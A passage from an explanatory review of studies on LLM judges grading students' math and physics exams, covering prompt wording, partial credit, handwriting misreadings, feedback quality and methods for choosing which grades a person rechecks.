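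The prompts' wording may explain this. The verification prompt requires the judge to check whether the steps after the first error are consistent with it, but not to decide how many points those steps should earn. Under the follow-through prompt, the judge must continue unclear work in the student's own direction and prefer the most charitable reading. Both prompts draw the judge's attention to the kind of credit behind the largest group of misses. None of the three prompts stated the exam's own rule for such cases, so the experiment doesn't show whether including it would have worked better.

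Examples did not help much either. When the prompt included one high-scoring and one low-scoring student response to the same problem, Gemini matched the experts on 38.3% of responses and was off by two points or more on 26.0%. Two examples from the ends of the scale may show the model little about how the experts score partly correct answers, where it most needs guidance.

### Are students' mistakes harder to predict?

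The researchers' alternative explanation is that students make more varied mistakes than models, which err in a few familiar ways, and that judges perform poorly on unexpected reasoning.

To measure this, they gave Qwen3-8B the beginning of a flawed passage and recorded the highest next-token probability it assigned to any token in the actual next step. The average was 0.11 for students' errors and 0.33 for models' errors. Models from two other families showed similar gaps. The researchers also converted the flawed passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The models' errors were 35% closer to their nearest neighbours than the students' were, but only 15% closer after the researchers removed the solutions by Qwen models.

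Students' mistakes may well be more varied, but these measurements don't show that variety causes the poor grading. Model-written text is usually easier for models to predict, and Qwen3-8B had written some of the solutions it was used to probe. The paper doesn't report a more direct test, which would compare students with each other and check whether the judge makes larger errors on the less predictable responses.

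Another of the paper's results counts against the explanation. When a model rewrote the students' steps in textbook style, with instructions not to change the reasoning, the average probability fell from 0.11 to 0.06. Rewording should hardly have changed the probability if it mainly reflected the reasoning, so it seems to depend a good deal on layout and phrasing.

Rewriting the responses helped rule out untidy presentation as the main cause. Of 72 responses that Gemini had badly misgraded, 64 were still off by at least two points after a rewrite. The worked cases suggest that much of the error comes from disagreement over how many points to deduct for a flaw. This disagreement may arise less often with model-written solutions if they contain fewer skipped steps and abandoned attempts, but nobody has counted how often these occur.

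All four judges did worse on the students' work, so the gap is fairly convincing. Its size is less certain, because with only 14 problems, one unusual marking scheme can shift the averages. The researchers also chose responses to cover a range of quality, so an ordinary class might produce fewer large grading errors. On the other hand, grading from photographs would be harder, because these judges read corrected English transcriptions, and the researchers had removed responses whose transcription errors might affect the grade.

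### Courses differ in how strict they are

*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) tested two grading policies on 28 submissions to a seven-question university exam in discrete mathematics. The baseline policy required explicit evidence and complete justification. The liberal policy gave credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation or presentation, but told the judge not to infer missing reasoning. The table gives the average error in points.

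| Judge | Per question, baseline | Per question, liberal | Exam total, baseline | Exam total, liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended | 2.48 | 1.88 | 12.66 | 8.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.50 | 2.01 | 12.46 | 8.16 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 2.29 | 1.87 | 15.96 | 11.25 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro Extended | 2.22 | 1.89 | 14.70 | 11.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.52 | 2.02 | 16.29 | 11.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.49 | 2.11 | 18.39 | 13.75 |

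The liberal policy brought every judge closer to the human scores, but even the best results are poor. The published figures imply that the students' totals covered a range of only about 30 points. If the totals were spread evenly over that range, a grader who gave every student the class average would have been off by an average of about 7.5 points, slightly less than the best judge was. No judge matched the human score on more than 22% of the questions, on average.

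The liberal policy also did not reliably improve the ranking of students. The correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's totals and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. With 28 students, both figures are very uncertain (roughly 0.26 to 0.78 and −0.04 to 0.63), so the drop could be due to chance.

Sapkota and Murshed added the liberal policy after noticing that the baseline graded too harshly in preliminary runs, so the improvement on this exam partly comes from fitting the prompt to the exam. In *RealMath-Eval*, many of the judge's large errors came from grading too generously, and the same change would probably have made its grades less accurate.

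Strictness caused problems in a proof-based course at Princeton too. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, had a graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate one and an o3-mini judge grade each of 30 submissions to a five-part proof question. Two copies of o3-mini each chose a level from the rubric, and a third copy picked the better of the two gradings. These are the agreement rates on the quality of the solution:

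| Part of the question | Graduate and undergraduate assistant | Graduate assistant and judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 73% |
| C | 73% | 63% |
| D | 70% | 67% |
| E | 93% | 33% |

The problem is clearest in the last part, where the judge agreed with the graduate assistant on only 10 of the 30 submissions. The two assistants almost always agreed with each other on this part, so the rubric was clear enough for people who knew the course. The later parts depended on the earlier ones, and the drop isn't visible in the average over the five parts (67%).

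When the judge and the assistants disagreed, the judge had often found a real mistake but assigned a lower level for it. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for taking a different approach from the instructor's solution, even though the prompt stated in capital letters that their work did not have to match that solution. A general instruction to accept other methods was therefore not enough.

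Mahinpei and colleagues had earlier compared four prompts on other problems from the course. Agreement on the quality of long proofs was highest when the prompt included the instructor's solution (40%), compared with 28% when it asked the judge to explain its reasoning and 13% when it included a graded example. The test was small and the intervals overlap, but the results support giving the judge more information about the problem before asking it to explain more.

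### Several errors and partial credit

A grading report that gives only a verdict and the first wrong step leaves out most of what a partial-credit grade depends on. In the trigonometry response, Gemini identified the same early mistake that led the experts to withhold most of the points, yet its score differed from theirs by nine points. Exam questions also often have independent parts, so a mistake in part (a) doesn't show how the student did on part (b). For such work, the report needs to list the points awarded for each part or checkpoint, the evidence for them, and whether an error came from earlier work.

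Language models have difficulty assigning partial credit accurately, even with a detailed marking scheme. Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, had GPT-5.5 grade 520 submissions from Indian Physics Olympiad exams and a university course in quantum mechanics. Much of the work was mathematical derivation. The model matched the official score on 63% of the 7,058 question parts in a first round and 70% in a second round with revised instructions. When the official grade was partial credit, it matched only 24.6% of the time in the first round and 32.8% in the second.

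The same judge chose the same five students for the national team as the official graders did, though it ranked them in a different order. Its errors on individual parts partly cancelled out over five exams. Total scores can therefore be good enough for selecting a team even when many of the individual marks are wrong. Those wrong marks still matter to a student who wants to know why an answer lost points.

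Some errors came from vague marking schemes. One quantum-mechanics question asked for a diagram of a rotation and a mathematical description of its operator. The original scheme gave one point for a correct diagram and two for the description, and left the grader to decide how to score incomplete answers. One student drew a circuit instead, and the judge gave 2 points out of 3, while the official score was 0.5. The researchers then split the three points into five specific items, such as labelled axes and a rotation by 2θ. With the new scheme, the judge gave that student 0.5, and its exact agreement with the official scores across the class rose from 15% to 45%.

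These gains are somewhat inflated, because Pathak and colleagues revised the scheme after studying disagreements on the same submissions. But the approach also works for human graders. Pathak and colleagues cite an experiment by Tang, Ambrose and Cheng in which four instructors scored 20 physics answers. On answers of middling quality, the instructors' agreement coefficient (1 is perfect) was 0.28 with a general rubric and 0.89 with a checklist.

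A more detailed rubric can cause errors if the judge has to apply all of it at once. *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence* (Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk, 2024), an early test, found that fine-grained rubrics for whole problems often led to bookkeeping errors. Grading the problems in parts was more reliable but tended to miss nuances. Current models probably make these bookkeeping errors less often, but having a program add up the points is still sensible.

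### Handwriting

When a model misreads handwritten work, the mistake can look like the student's. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (Levine, Aenlle and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 600 photographed solutions from two University of Illinois courses. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the instructors on 95% of rubric items. Misreading the page caused 87% of its errors and misapplying the rubric caused the other 13%, so rewording the rubric could have fixed few of them.

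Some of the misreadings helped the student. Gemini gave undeserved credit about two and a half times as often as it withheld deserved credit. With blurred or rotated photographs, the models occasionally reported text that was not on the page, and the invented text sometimes resembled the reference solution. The model transcribed and graded in one call and could see the reference solution if one was provided, which may have made such inventions more likely. Levine and colleagues chose a single call because earlier work had found it more accurate than separate calls.

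Context can improve or worsen a model's reading of handwriting. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to transcribe calculus quizzes from the University of California, Irvine, and included the problem in the prompt. One student wrote 1 − 2/3 with a minus sign so faint that a specialised transcription tool read it as the mixed number 1⅔. GPT-4.1 mini inferred the minus sign from the surrounding work. It produced usable transcriptions of 84% of 171 difficult solutions, compared with 55% for the specialised tool.

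The same ability led the model to write full solutions for boxes students left blank and to correct mistakes while transcribing them. Printing the words "Solution" and "Final Answer" inside the boxes suppressed the invented solutions. Instructing the model not to correct errors reduced silent corrections to fewer than 2% of the sample. Even rare corrections are a serious problem for a judge looking for the first wrong step, because they remove the error it has to find.

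The model also sometimes transcribed crossed-out work as part of the answer, and attempts to suppress it often removed valid work nearby. On the ETH calculus exam, some students wrote on the wrong page, where the judge couldn't see their work. A grading report for handwritten work should therefore have a separate field for passages the judge could not read or find, so that they aren't marked incorrect by default.

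### Is the feedback any good?

Independent reviewers at Irvine checked the judge's grading and feedback on 3,851 responses and rated it fully correct on 79.8%, acceptable on 9.6% and incorrect on 10.7%. Some errors came from transcription. The judge also tended to penalise valid methods that the rubric didn't list and to reward explanations that followed the familiar steps but contained bad reasoning. In a survey of 301 students, about 60% called the feedback mostly or very accurate, and just over half preferred feedback from a teaching assistant. The models dated from early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

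The Princeton study suggests that the judge's feedback can be useful even when its grade isn't. Thirteen other teaching assistants ranked comments without knowing who had written them. In the 81 rankings that included comments from both human graders, the judge's feedback came first 28 times, more often than either human grader's, and last 23 times. The assistants liked detailed comments on work with major errors but found them too long for work that was nearly right. When neither human grader had commented, the assistants preferred to write their own feedback in 60 of 112 rankings.

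Both results measure what graders and reviewers thought of the feedback, not whether students learned more from it. They still support changing the prompt so that the judge writes a full analysis for the instructor and a separate, shorter comment for the student, with little or no comment on correct work.

### Which grades should a person check?

The simplest way to find unreliable grades is to have the judge report its confidence. GPT-5.5 did this in the second round of the physics study, and its grades were much less accurate where it reported medium or low confidence. On the final selection exams, it flagged 174 of 1,898 question parts for low confidence or human review. Of the 1,724 parts it did not flag, 87 were still more than a point away from the official score. The published percentages imply that about 147 parts were that far off in total, so checking the flagged 9% would have caught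 only about 40% of the large errors.

Disagreement between repeated gradings gave a similar result with an older model. Chen and Wan (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations*, had GPT-4o grade written physics explanations five times against three yes-or-no criteria. They measured the disagreement by its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ 5

Here pᵢ is the share of the five runs that gave outcome i. H is 0 when all five runs agree and 1 when all five differ. A four-to-one split gives 0.31 and a three-to-two split gives 0.42, so with the threshold of 0.4, a response goes to a person when fewer than four runs agree. Reviewing the 10% to 15% of responses above the threshold caught about 40% of the grades that differed from those of both human graders.

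Either method finds errors much faster than a random check, but both miss more than half of them. A fixed rule can target a known weakness. Yu and colleagues flagged responses that had a correct final answer but received less than full credit. This should catch points lost to a misread page or an unfamiliar method, but it cannot catch undeserved credit for a wrong answer. They describe these rules as simple heuristics and have not measured how many errors the rules catch.

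How much work a judge saves depends on the standard its grades must meet. In *CHiL(L)Grader*, by Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), a system with calibrated confidence scores graded 35% to 65% of short answers by itself, depending on the dataset, with a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.80, and sent the rest to people. Short answers are easier to grade than multi-step solutions, and the results from the ETH calculus exam were less favourable.

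For that exam, Kortemeyer and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates each student's ability and each rubric item's difficulty from the judge's grades. The model predicts the probability p that a student with ability θ earns an item of difficulty b, where a is how sharply the item separates strong from weak students:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The judge gives a score s from 0 to 1. The risk is |s − p|, and the method sends high-risk grades to a person. The student with the sign error was strong, so the low grades looked surprising and the method flagged them.

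The same rule could be unfair to weaker students. Suppose the model predicts a 20% chance that a student will earn an item, the student earns it, and the judge wrongly awards nothing. The risk is only 0.2, so with a limit of 0.3, no person reviews the mistake. For a student with a predicted chance of 90%, the same mistake would have a risk of 0.9, and a person would review it.

With a limit of 0.3, people had to grade about a fifth of the items. The judge's scores then explained 89% of the variation in the teaching assistants' scores, up from 85% with no checks. A stricter setting lowered the limit to 0.2 and also sent nearly every item with no credit to a person, which would protect the weaker student in the example. This raised the explained variation to 95%, but people had to grade about 70% of the items.
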